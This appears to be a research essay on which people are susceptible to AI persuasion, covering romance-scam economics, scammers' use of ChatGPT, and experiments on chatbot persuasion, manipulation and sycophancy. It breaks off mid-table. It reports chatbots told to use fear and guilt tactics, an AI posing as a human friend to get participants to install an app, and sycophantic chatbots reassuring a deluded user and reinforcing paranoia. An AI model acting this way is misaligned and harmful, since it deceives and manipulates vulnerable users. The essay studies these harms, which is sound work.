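Scammers' selection of targets can also hide a risk. They seldom try months of affection on poor people, so even if few poor people appear among the victims, we can't conclude that they would resist it. An ordinary chatbot doesn't drop users for being poor, slow to reply or sceptical, and romance-baiting records contain very little evidence about how such people would fare with one.

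### When a target is worth pursuing

Scammers select their targets because conversation costs them something. In the simplest case, a target is worth pursuing if

chance of payment × payment > cost of the attempt

Suppose that one courtship takes $200 of labour and that a successful one brings in $5,000. The scammer then needs a chance of at least 200 ÷ 5,000, or 4 percent. If a chatbot can do the same work for $2 of computing, a chance of 0.04 percent is enough, which is one person in 2,500. (All of these figures are invented.) Cheap conversation also makes small payments worthwhile:

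| Cost of one attempt | Chance needed if the target would pay $5,000 | Chance needed if the target would pay $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 4% | Never worth it |
| $2 | 0.04% | 4% |

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out a more general version. A scammer can't see who would pay, so he has to judge from signs such as a wealthy address. He can waste effort on someone who never pays, which Herley calls a false positive, or miss a profit by ignoring someone who would have paid. Unless he gets better signs, he can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other.

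A scammer's best strategy depends on how rare potential payers are. In one of Herley's examples, a success brings in nine times what a failed attempt costs, and the scammer can rank a random payer above a random non-payer 90 percent of the time. If one person in ten would pay, he makes the most money by pursuing about 25 percent of the population, which includes 82 percent of the potential payers. If one in a hundred would pay, he does best by pursuing 1.6 percent of the population, which includes 34 percent of the potential payers. Pursuing more people to find the rest would waste too much effort on those who wouldn't pay.

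Herley's "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" argues that a far-fetched story saves scammers work. An email about a Nigerian fortune takes almost no effort to send, but each reply begins a long correspondence. The story puts off people who would have backed out later, so those who do answer are unusually likely to pay. A study of the victims would find them very credulous, partly because the scammer wrote the email to attract credulous people.

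Herley's formula can also show what cheaper conversation would do. Take the case in which one person in a hundred would pay, and cut the cost of an attempt to a hundredth, as in the change from $200 to $2. The best strategy becomes

people pursued: 63 percent of the population, up from 1.6 percent

potential payers reached: 98 percent, up from 34 percent

The number of victims would almost triple, and nearly forty times as many people would talk with a scammer. The exact numbers depend on Herley's illustrative assumptions, but both would rise regardless. A scammer who hardly needs to select targets would reach many people whom human scammers now ignore. Studying his victims would also tell researchers more about susceptibility, because differences in exposure would have less effect on who became a victim.

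### What scammers did in 2026

The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to AI models, which is a reason to doubt that this change was close. Greenberg (2026), in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, adds that compounds pay their captives little or nothing and sometimes collect a ransom for releasing them. For such a compound, the figure of $200 per target for labour may therefore be far too high. But even unpaid workers have limited hours, and time spent on poor targets leaves less for rich ones, which would explain why compounds with nearly free labour still select targets so carefully.

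All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish their English, translate messages and draft replies. None described an AI system that ran the whole line stage by itself.

Reports from 2026 show somewhat more automation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, probably based in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist answered the men first. Human workers, helped by ChatGPT and some automated messages, then took over on Telegram. The network also used ChatGPT to produce daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in the final extraction. Even with the first contact automated, the scammers still chose targets who looked wealthy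 and estimated what each one was worth.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an operation still staffed by people, who used ChatGPT to create false identities, write and translate messages, advertise "chatter" jobs and keep records of workers' debts. AP's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) reports that one trafficked worker, using software built on American AI models, targeted some 50,000 people in a month. That is about 1,700 a day, so he can't have courted most of them for long. The software seems to have helped him more with contacting many people than with the slower work of winning a victim's trust.

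These reports could easily miss a fully automated scam. OpenAI sees what happens on its own service, and the AP investigation relied heavily on leaked files and interviews from staffed compounds. An operation using downloadable AI models would not appear in either. Erin West, a former prosecutor who leads an anti-scam organisation, told Greenberg that automated scammers could work from a two-bedroom apartment.

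AI developers also try to prevent this use. Anthropic told Greenberg that its model Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97 percent of simulated romance-scam conversations. Gressel's team replied that the test probably covered whole scams, including the request for money, rather than just the harmless-looking friendship that comes first.

### A week with one human and one AI partner

In early 2025, Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI system could handle the line stage alone. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its wider network. Thirty-two people started the main study and 22 finished. Those who finished were 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries, and most had degrees. The researchers told participants the study was about how people form relationships online.

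Each participant texted two partners for seven days and had to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a human and the other was an AI system, but the participants did not know this. Both partners followed a weeklong plan based on scammers' playbooks, though they kept the conversations platonic. The AI partner began with food, hobbies and childhood memories, and on the fourth day it claimed to be ill to win sympathy. On the last day each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, in place of the fake investment.

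Participants gave the AI partner an average trust score of 3.78 out of 5 and the human partner 3.31. The p-value was 0.007, which means that if people trusted both kinds of partner equally, a difference this large would turn up by chance in about 7 of every 1,000 such experiments. The AI partner did best on emotional trust and sense of connection. Its lead on reliability, which included whether the partner would turn up to a planned meeting, could have been due to chance.

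The difference in compliance was larger but less certain. The AI partner persuaded 46 percent of participants to install the app and the human partners persuaded 18 percent, or about 10 people and 4 people. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but give no p-value for it. Because everyone had both partners, a suitable test looks only at the people who said yes to one and no to the other. How many there were depends on the overlap between the two groups, which the published percentages don't reveal:

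| Said yes to both | Only to the AI | Only to the human | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

At the usual 0.05 threshold, the difference is statistically significant only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI. That is quite possible, since some people will install anything a friend recommends, but a single exception would make the result inconclusive.

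Ten of the 32 people who started withdrew. The researchers attributed this to a lack of time or interest, not distress, but many real targets escape because they lose interest. If all ten would have refused both requests, compliance falls to 31 percent for the AI and 13 percent for the humans. The AI is still ahead, but neither figure is a good estimate of compliance in the general population.

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, although Greenberg's article calls the human texter an expert in romance scams. Real scam workers have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. Gressel and colleagues accept that professionals would probably have done better, so the experiment can't show that AI beats a real scammer.

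The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI partner asked for help with a productivity app that it claimed to have worked on and had first mentioned two days earlier. Only the AI's request was for a favour to a new friend, so some people may have complied because of the request and not because of who made it. The researchers had a good reason to vary the requests, since identical ones from two strangers would have looked suspicious, but they could still have had the human and the AI swap requests for half of the participants.

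Even with these weaknesses, the trust result is fairly strong evidence that AI could hold a friendly conversation for a week at least as well as a briefly trained person. It is weaker evidence about ordinary assistants, because the participants thought they were getting to know a human, and only one worked out the truth unaided. The study was also far too small to show which kinds of people trusted the AI most. Answering that question requires the larger experiments with persuasive chatbots.

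### Availability, tirelessness and memory

The messages in the same experiment are the best evidence that availability matters. Participants sent between 70 and 80 percent of their messages to the AI partner, which answered within minutes and tried to restart the conversation after a long silence. The human partners fitted their chats into a working day. One participant called the AI's company "almost addictive". The AI may therefore have won more trust just by being available more often, even if it was no better at conversation. The researchers also limited the AI's availability by making it go offline at night, which Allan Brooks's chatbot never did.

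A human scammer can also be very attentive. Fortune (2026) reported that a woman called Crenshaw received 20,000 text messages from "Brandon", a man who asked her to pray with him every day. The chatbot conversations that Moore and colleagues collected from people who reported psychological harm were about that long on average. But a chatbot can give that much attention to many more people at once. A scam compound has to ration its attention, and gives most of it to the targets who seem likely to pay.

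Tirelessness is slightly different, because someone may answer every message and still grow bored or irritable. One participant in the experiment described the AI partner as a very good listener who was interested in everything he had to say. But the researchers measured trust only once, at the end of the week, so they can't show that the AI stayed patient while the humans tired, and a week is too short to test this properly anyway. Brooks is still the clearest example. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times and got reassurance every time. A friend would probably have lost patience much sooner, and an irritable answer might have helped him.

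Human scammers struggle to remember which victim is which. Hyland, another woman in the Fortune article, now thinks her scammer called her "my queen" and "my love" to avoid using the wrong name. Good memory may help a chatbot keep up a relationship over months, but the experiment gives no sign that the AI won people's trust by remembering more. The AI partner worked from daily summaries and recent messages, and it sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice. Participants accepted its excuse that it was being forgetful that day, and on average they still trusted it more than the human partner.

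### Personalization and persuasive skill

Human scammers adapt their approach to each target, and a chatbot can do the same using whatever its user has revealed. Experiments give limited support to the common expectation that this personalization is the main danger of persuasive AI.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which the AI model GPT-4 wrote political messages tailored to up to nine facts about the reader. On average, these were no more persuasive than one well-written message for everybody. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tried three stronger methods: telling the model what the person initially thought about the issue, training it further on personalized conversations, and using a second model to pick the reply most likely to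 persuade that person. According to the survey, personalizing in these ways had a comparatively small effect.

Other studies in the survey found that personalization did help, particularly when the message closely matched a person's values, beliefs or personality. The findings may conflict partly because the researchers used different information to personalize the messages. It is hard to predict which argument will persuade a woman if you know only that she is 45 and has a degree, and easier if you know what she cares about. The survey also points out that a system that can personalize can still use a general message when that works best, so it is more useful to ask how and when personalization helps.

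Small effects in political experiments are weak evidence about long private conversations, where the effect could be larger. Most of these experiments tested whether a tailored argument changes an opinion. A romance scammer who knows that his target misses her late husband uses that knowledge to become important to her, and does not argue for anything until much later. Brooks's chatbot did not need a profile of him, because he told it what he found exciting.

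Hackenburg and colleagues also found that larger models were more persuasive when all had received the same training for conversation, but size had no reliable effect among models that developers had each trained in their own way. Differences in this training seem to have mattered more than size. According to Chandra and colleagues, models also learn to be sycophantic during this training. A chatbot's persuasiveness may therefore depend a great deal on its developer's choices.

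*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools studies that compared persuasive messages from AI models with messages from humans, and finds practically no difference on average. The AI messages did better by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 percent range from −0.05 to 0.09. But the results varied a lot from study to study, and chance explains only about a quarter of that variation, so AI probably has an advantage in some settings and a disadvantage in others.

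One possible reason for the lack of an average difference is that the human persuaders had little to gain. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) tested human persuaders who earned money when they succeeded. Participants took a ten-question quiz, earning money for correct answers, while either a human or an AI model tried to steer them towards a particular answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. In the first experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the paid humans, whether it was arguing for the right answer or the wrong one.

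The quiz is closer to fraud than a political message is, because people who believed a false argument lost money. But the stakes were small, and a persuader rarely has to overcome a strong opinion about a trivia question. An AI model can also produce a confident explanation on almost any subject, which helps in a quiz but may matter less to someone deciding whether to send her savings to a man she loves.

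These comparisons suggest that a single message from a chatbot is about as persuasive as one from a person, and sometimes more so. A chatbot could still do much more harm than a person if it sends many more messages. In that case, researchers who want to know how dangerous a chatbot is would learn more from how long people use it than from how persuasive it is in one sitting.

### Cost

The cost of AI matters to a scammer because it determines whom he pursues, and the evidence on whether AI is cheaper is mixed. With an ordinary assistant, cost hardly affects who gets attention. Brooks paid $20 a month and talked to ChatGPT for some 300 hours in three weeks, or about 7 cents an hour. Nobody had to decide whether he was worth that much time, whereas a human con artist would have decided in the first few days and might well have dropped a man who kept asking whether any of it was real.

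Scammers choose their targets, and their choices shaped the fraud data. A chatbot is cheap enough to run that nobody has to choose who talks to it. The people who talk to one for hundreds of hours decide to do so themselves, and whatever made them stay, such as curiosity, loneliness or free time, may not be what a scammer looks for.

### What an ordinary assistant lacks

An assistant that merely agrees with its user has no plan to extract anything. Its developer may profit from return visits, but nobody has worked out a "kill" value for the user or scheduled a handover to a specialist. A scammer steers the conversation towards a payment. A conversation with an assistant can go in many directions, and one that starts with the number pi will usually end with a correct explanation of pi. The traits of fraud victims should therefore predict harm from an assistant less well than harm from a scam,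 because many vulnerable users will never have a conversation with the assistant that turns harmful.

A scammer leaves when the victim's money runs out, but a chatbot has no plan to complete and so no point at which it would end the conversation. A false belief can therefore keep growing for as long as the user wants to discuss it.

Scammers also need secrecy. The network that OpenAI described in July told its targets to keep their conversations secret, and workers interviewed by Gressel and colleagues moved people to encrypted apps and persuaded them to delete their dating apps. An ordinary assistant does not depend on secrecy. A user can show the whole conversation to a sister or paste it into another chatbot, and no accomplice will try to stop them. Relatives may therefore have a better chance of helping than they do in scams; living with other people did not reliably protect victims of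 mail fraud. Some users become secretive anyway, as Brooks and James did, but then the secrecy is a warning sign that developed during the conversations, so researchers should record when it began and not treat it as a trait the user already had.

Finally, most scams end in a loss that exposes them. Margaret Loke began to ask questions when her account froze. In the seven-day experiment, the researchers revealed the deception themselves. Nearly all the participants had believed in the AI partner until then. Once they were told that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it, and oddities they had explained away made sense to them.

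An assistant's user may never have such a moment. No account freezes when a theory is wrong, and the user can take a new objection back to the chatbot to discuss. Brooks found out because he thought to ask Gemini. This also affects the evidence, since researchers mostly hear from people who have stopped believing or whose families have stepped in. Someone who is still convinced sees no harm to report, like the mail fraud victims who were still waiting for their prize.

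## Who changes their mind in experiments with persuasive chatbots

Experiments can include people whom case reports miss, because researchers measure every participant, even those who still believe what a chatbot told them. Researchers can also have everyone talk to the same chatbot for about the same time, which makes differences in how much people change their minds a better guide to susceptibility than most fraud records. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 recruited hundreds or thousands of people, and in most of them the chatbots shifted people's views on average, but very few could show whose minds changed most.

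### What it takes to show that some people are more persuadable

To test whether chatbots persuade lonely people more easily, researchers need to measure loneliness before the conversation and randomly assign people to a chatbot or a control group. They then compare the chatbot's effect on lonely people with its effect on everyone else. If the effects differ, loneliness is a moderator, a characteristic that makes an effect larger or smaller.

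The control group matters because people change their answers even when nobody persuades them. Someone who has hardly thought about a policy may rate it 40 out of 100 now and 55 a quarter of an hour later. In this invented example, lonely people change more than others with the chatbot, but also without it:

lonely: 12 points with the chatbot − 6 points in the control group = 6 points

not lonely: 8 points with the chatbot − 2 points in the control group = 6 points

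The chatbot persuaded both groups equally. A study without a control group would have reported that lonely people were half as persuadable again.

Researchers usually run the comparison as a single calculation:

*change* = *a* + *b*₁ × chatbot + *b*₂ × trait + *b*₃ × chatbot × trait

Here *b*₂ is how much people with the trait differ from others when there is no chatbot, and *b*₃ is how much the chatbot's effect differs between them. Only *b*₃ shows whether a trait is a moderator. Many papers adjust for traits without estimating *b*₃. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), for example, conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, and the result held after adjustment for age, gender, education and income. We can't tell from this whether the chatbot had more effect on the old than on the young.

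Testing for a moderator takes many more people than measuring an average effect. With *N* people split equally between chatbot and control, and answers whose standard deviation is σ, the standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√*N*. If half the people have the trait, the standard error of the difference between the two halves is 4σ/√*N*, which is twice as large. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of *N*, it takes four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size, and the difference is usually smaller than the effect itself. For an 80 percent chance of success, the numbers are roughly:

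- 780 people to detect an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations
- 3,100 people to detect a difference of 0.2 between two equal halves
- 12,500 people to detect a difference of 0.1 between two equal halves
- 35,000 people to detect a difference of 0.1 if only a tenth of the participants have the trait

Checking whether an effect is statistically significant in each group separately doesn't show whether the groups differ, though small samples can tempt researchers to do it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives separate estimates for participants who had named sycophancy as a downside of AI and for those who had not. In one comparison, an ordinary chat had a significant effect of 0.108 on people who hadn't named it and a non-significant effect of 0.071 on people who had. Chance could easily explain the gap of 0.037, which has a standard error of about 0.056. A parallel estimate puts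 the gap at 0.113, a little over twice its standard error, so it remains an open question whether awareness protects people. A more sycophantic chat had no reliable effect on either group.

Testing many traits makes it more likely that one will seem to matter by chance. If none of 14 independent traits matters, the chance that at least one will pass the usual 5 percent significance threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. Careful researchers therefore use a stricter threshold when they test several traits, but this also makes real differences harder to find.

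### Ten thousand people, three topics and three countries

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two food supplements. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject.

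About a third of the participants learned from cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the chatbot, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a particular direction. The researchers told the chatbot to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, with half of these people. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

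Afterwards, participants could act on their view by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and by giving up or staking part of a small bonus. Each cell in the table gives the percentages for the cards, the chatbot with only a goal, and the chatbot told to manipulate, in that order.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the side the cards or chatbot favoured | 31 / 46 / 49 | 35 / 62 / 65 | 46 / 41 / 55 |
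| Already on that side or neutral, and moved much further | 47 / 55 / 56 | 17 / 42 / 49 | 58 / 50 / 59 |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 34 / 39 / 40 | 17 / 19 / 20 | 20 / 21 / 21 |
| Gave up or staked money | 12 / 15 / 15 | 52 / 60 / 62 | 10 / 10 / 11 |

In finance, the chatbot was clearly better than the cards at changing views and getting people to stake money. On public policy, it changed views and got more signatures, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, it had no reliable effect on what people did, and the version given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening views.

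These differences between topics make it doubtful that some people are easy to persuade whatever the topic and others hard. The same person might resist a chatbot selling supplements but follow one recommending a fund, just as different people lose money to different scams. However, the study's design explains part of the difference between topics. The health cards, written as reviews by other users, were unusually convincing, and participants found the health chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the others.

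Telling the chatbot to manipulate people did not make it more successful in the policy conversations, although 30 percent of its replies then contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 9 percent when it had only a goal. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, possibly because the chatbot tried them on people who were already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues found differences between countries on every outcome. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, for instance, they were more willing to commit money or sign up for something, although their existing views strengthened less often. But these comparisons pooled the experimental conditions, so they show how often people in each country changed their views or acted, not how much the chatbot increased those rates. People in India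 may have been more willing to sign a petition whatever they had read. In the formula, the comparisons estimate something close to *b*₂.

The researchers also asked about AI literacy and attitudes to AI, and participants in the finance studies answered three standard questions on financial knowledge. The researchers compared results by prompt, topic and country, but not by these traits. The finance studies had 3,309 participants and a control group, so their data could provide a useful test of whether financial knowledge protects people from a chatbot's bad advice. But participants answered the questions after the conversation, which may have changed how much they thought they knew about AI.

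### Prior opinions and knowledge

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested 14 traits in experiments that compared AI with human persuaders. People in Britain discussed a policy by text with an AI model or with a person, such as an ordinary volunteer or a champion debater. Compared with a non-political conversation, the AI moved opinions by about 14 points out of 100, more than any group of humans did.

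Only two of the 14 traits reliably changed the size of the AI's lead over the humans. The lead was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 points among those fairly favourable to it, partly because people who already agree have less room to move. It was 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups examined.

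This is good evidence that AI's advantage over human persuaders doesn't depend on reaching one kind of person. It is weaker evidence about who is persuadable. If a trait made people five points easier for both humans and AI to persuade, the AI's lead would be the same among people with and without the trait. A test for such a trait would compare the AI with the control conversation in each group.

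Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This may make low wariness hard to study in this setting. If hardly anyone can recognise a false claim from the conversation alone, the people who avoid harm will mostly be those who check claims elsewhere, and a 14-minute chat on a survey site gives participants little reason to check.

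### Replies that take the user's side

What happened to Allan Brooks is closer to sycophancy than to political argument. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on sycophancy. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel in which most online readers had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either reasonable or unjustified.

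People who got the sycophantic reply felt more in the right, by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined quarrel and 1.0 point in the real one. They were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.5 and 0.5 points respectively. They also rated the reply as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. If flattery brings people back, it gives the chatbot more chances to mislead them.

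Neither experiment had a group without an AI reply, so the one-point difference could come from flattery making people surer of themselves, criticism making them less sure, or both. The critical chatbot was not neutral, because its instructions described the user's actions as "morally unacceptable".

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the effect of sycophancy varied with age, gender, ethnicity, personality, attitudes to AI, and knowledge and use of it. After correcting for the number of tests, they found one difference. In the imagined quarrel, sycophancy did more to make people feel in the right if they liked AI, but this difference did not reliably appear in the live conversations. Older people who read about the imagined quarrel felt slightly less in the right whichever reply they got, but there was no reliable sign that sycophancy affected their judgement more or less than younger people's.

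From these results, Cheng and colleagues suggest that anyone can be susceptible to sycophantic AI, not only vulnerable people. The experiments do show that ordinary adults are affected. They don't show that everyone is affected equally, as a rough calculation from the live experiment makes clear. The 95 percent range for the effect was 0.81 to 1.26 points, so its standard error was about 0.115. Comparing two equal halves of the sample doubles that to 0.23, and for an 80 percent chance of detection a difference needs to be about 2.8 standard errors:

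2.8 × 0.23 ≈ 0.64 points

Sycophancy could have moved half of the participants by 1.25 points and the other half by 0.8, and the experiment would probably not have detected the difference. The correction for multiple tests makes detection even less likely.

### Personality, AI literacy and trust

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, May 2026) examined whether people who understand AI are more likely to resist it, as part of an experiment on a chatbot's style. In the experiment, 407 people in Britain read experts' recommendation on a budget for flood barriers in an invented city, decided whether to approve it and said how confident they were in the experts. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

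The chatbot gave everyone the same arguments, but in four styles. Its tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis, and it either did or did not explain its points using the person's job or hobbies. The neutral chatbot without personal references reduced confidence in the experts most. Adding either warmth or personal references alone weakened the effect by about 7 points out of 100, but a chatbot with both was about as persuasive as one with neither. In every style, more than half of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

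None of the five main personality traits predicted how much confidence people lost. AI literacy, which participants rated themselves, gave a stranger set of results:

- People with higher literacy had less trust in the chatbot's competence.
- They did not lose reliably more or less confidence in the experts.
- They were more likely to end up rejecting the experts' budget.

People who say they know AI well may trust their ability to judge its arguments, and so act on the ones they find convincing. That would resemble the overconfidence some fraud victims have about money. Yazan and colleagues offer a similar explanation but did not test it.

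Everyone in this experiment spoke to a chatbot, so it can show which traits go with changing one's mind but not which traits make people easier for a chatbot to persuade. Some people may have changed their decision only because the researchers asked twice. The null results are also imprecise. The estimated link between AI literacy and lost confidence was 0.08 standard deviations, and its p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.21. That range includes 0.14, the approximate size of the link between cognitive decline and scam susceptibility.

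A better way to study AI literacy is to teach it to some people at random. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) does this with an exercise in which people play a language model in training. A chatbot then tried to persuade participants in one of three tasks, involving a charity donation, a request for payment or a hotel. The training had no statistically significant effect within any single task. Trained participants paid less than others when the chatbot asked for payment but gave more to charity. The groups in each task were too small to rule out a useful effect, and a modest effect across all three tasks together is still possible.

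Asking people how much they trust a chatbot isn't a dependable substitute for measuring what they do, either. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people discussed a charity with one of eight chatbots with different personalities. Personality had no overall effect on donations. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and felt worse after talking to them, but tended to give more. Across all participants, though, those who saw their chatbot as trustworthy and competent differed in their donation behavior from those who didn't. A survey that asked only about trust could still miss someone who distrusts a chatbot and pays anyway, as Jean Booth paid a boyfriend she half knew to be invented.

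### Preferring a chatbot is different from being persuaded by it

Loneliness and distress are the traits people most often suspect of making chatbots dangerous. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, come closest to studying these traits. They recruited 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. The adolescents and parents read two short conversations in which a chatbot comforted a pupil whose ideas had been ignored by classmates. In one, the chatbot spoke like a friend, with phrases such as "I've got your back". In the other, it was kind but said AI has no feelings.

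Among adolescents who stated a preference or liked both equally, 67 percent preferred the friendly chatbot and 14 percent the more detached one. For parents, the figures were 53 and 29 percent. Adolescents also found the friendly chatbot more human and trustworthy and felt emotionally closer to it, but they did not reliably rate it as more helpful.

Those who preferred the friendly style were having a harder time. The table uses scales on which the average young person scores 50 and the standard deviation is 10.

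| Measure | Preferred the friendly chatbot | Preferred the detached chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of family relationships | 46.6 | 51.9 |
| Stress | 55.8 | 51.6 |
| Anxiety | 51.3 | 44.9 |

These differences are around half a standard deviation, which is large compared with most of the differences between fraud victims and other people. But only about 35 adolescents preferred the detached chatbot, so the estimates are uncertain. The result for social isolation, the measure closest to loneliness, was weaker, with no reliable difference between any two groups. Depression did not differ reliably either. Two-thirds of the adolescents preferred the friendly chatbot, so preferring it can't be used to identify a vulnerable minority.

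Nobody in this study talked to a chatbot, and the researchers did not try to change anyone's mind. An anxious teenager may like a friendly chatbot and still ignore its advice, and another teenager who finds it silly may believe what it says about history. Preference may help to predict who starts a conversation with a chatbot and who comes back. Kim and colleagues cite survey evidence that adolescents and young adults who turn to chatbots for support are lonelier than those who don't, which fits that idea. This evidence doesn't show whether the loneliness came first, or whether lonely users are easier to persuade.

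Older people may also like an agreeable assistant. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) asked 140 older adults to judge how a voice assistant explained its reminders and emergency alerts to a fictional man living at home. The participants rated the assistant more favourably when it sounded agreeable. The study had no younger group and did not measure persuasion, so it doesn't show whether age makes people easier to persuade.

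### Which fraud risk factors the experiments have tested

Taken together, these experiments have tested personality and opinions about AI more thoroughly than the traits that matter most in fraud research.

| Fraud risk factor | Closest evidence from the chatbot experiments |
|---|---|
| Low wariness | No direct measure. Liking AI strengthened the effect of sycophancy in an imagined quarrel, but not reliably in live chats (Cheng and colleagues) |
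| Cognitive decline | None |
| Age | Did not reliably change the effect of sycophancy (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Loneliness | A weak link between isolation and preferring a friendly chatbot; no test of persuasion (Kim and colleagues) |
| Financial fragility | None |
| Financial knowledge | Measured after the chat, but not compared with the results (Akbulut and colleagues) |
| Impulsiveness | No direct measure. Conscientiousness did not reliably change the effect of sycophancy (Cheng and colleagues) or predict lost confidence in experts (Yazan and colleagues) |
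| Credulity | None |
| Not having heard of the scam | AI had a larger lead over human persuaders among people who knew less about the issue (Hackenburg and colleagues) |

Even the result on age covers a narrow range. Participants were 38 on average in one of the sycophancy experiments and 36 in the other, so there can't have been many as old as the people in the simulated government scam.

Most of the participants came from the same kind of paid survey websites that Toomey used, which people with dementia would rarely join. Researchers then remove people who seem careless. Cheng and colleagues excluded 60 people who failed attention checks, and Yazan and colleagues excluded 12 who could not repeat a word the chatbot had given them and 5 who took more than about 40 minutes. These exclusions are sensible ways to improve the data, but they are also likely to remove people with poor memory or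 concentration. A person in the middle of a manic episode or a bereavement is unlikely to sign up.

Recruiting more people from the same websites would only partly help. If one adult in a hundred were extremely vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot, and such people signed up as readily as anyone else, an experiment with 800 participants would include about eight of them, four with each version of the chatbot. That is too few to noticeably affect the average results. Researchers would have to recruit such people deliberately, for instance through memory clinics or support groups, but no ethics board would let a chatbot encourage a delusion in someone prone to one.

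The conversations were also short. In the political experiments they typically lasted 14 minutes. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Brooks's conversation lasted three weeks. Loneliness could matter a great deal over that time, by bringing someone back every evening, even if it made no difference in a single short conversation.

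## Who reports delusions reinforced by chatbots

Researchers can study people with chatbot-reinforced delusions only after the harm has happened. They have used reports from a support group, psychiatric records, a survey and saved conversations. As with fraud data, each source leaves out different people. The way a chatbot might strengthen a delusion also suggests whom to look for.

### How a belief can grow in conversation

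Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that the user and the chatbot strengthen a belief in each other. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. The process would run like this:

1. The user offers an idea, such as a suspicion about colleagues.
2. The chatbot, being sycophantic, agrees and adds detail. It can write as fluently and confidently about a false idea as about a true one.
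3. The user takes the reply for an independent opinion and comes back more certain. People generally give more weight to information that fits what they already believe.
4. The stronger version of the idea is now part of the conversation. Because a chatbot bases each reply on everything written so far, its next reply builds on that version.
5. The user talks less to other people, who might have objected, and the cycle starts again with fewer interruptions.

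In Chandra and colleagues' mathematical model, only the user's belief changed over time. Dohnány and colleagues think the chatbot's side of the conversation drifts too.

They tested this in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an office worker whose team had gone to lunch without them, and another copy played the chatbot. The researchers varied how paranoid the worker was and gave the chatbot one of six personalities, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A more paranoid message from either side tended to bring a more paranoid answer from the other. The coefficient was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user. An extra point of paranoia in the user's message would therefore come back to the user as roughly

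0.450 × 0.374 ≈ 0.17 points

An echo of that size would soon fade by itself. Paranoia keeps growing only if both sides also hold on to much of what they have already expressed, and a language model playing a worried employee may do this quite differently from a person. The researchers had also told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The simulation therefore shows that the process is possible, but it is weak evidence that real users go through it. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

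If they are right, some people should be at greater risk than others. People with psychosis tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence, so each agreeable reply may convince them more. Socially anxious people may prefer a companion who can't reject them. Isolated people have fewer friends to tell them they are wrong.

The process resembles a long con in some ways. The table compares it with romance-baiting, as insiders described it in interviews with Gressel and colleagues.

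| | Romance-baiting | A delusion that grows with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A stranger contacts many people and keeps the promising ones | The user begins, often with an ordinary question |
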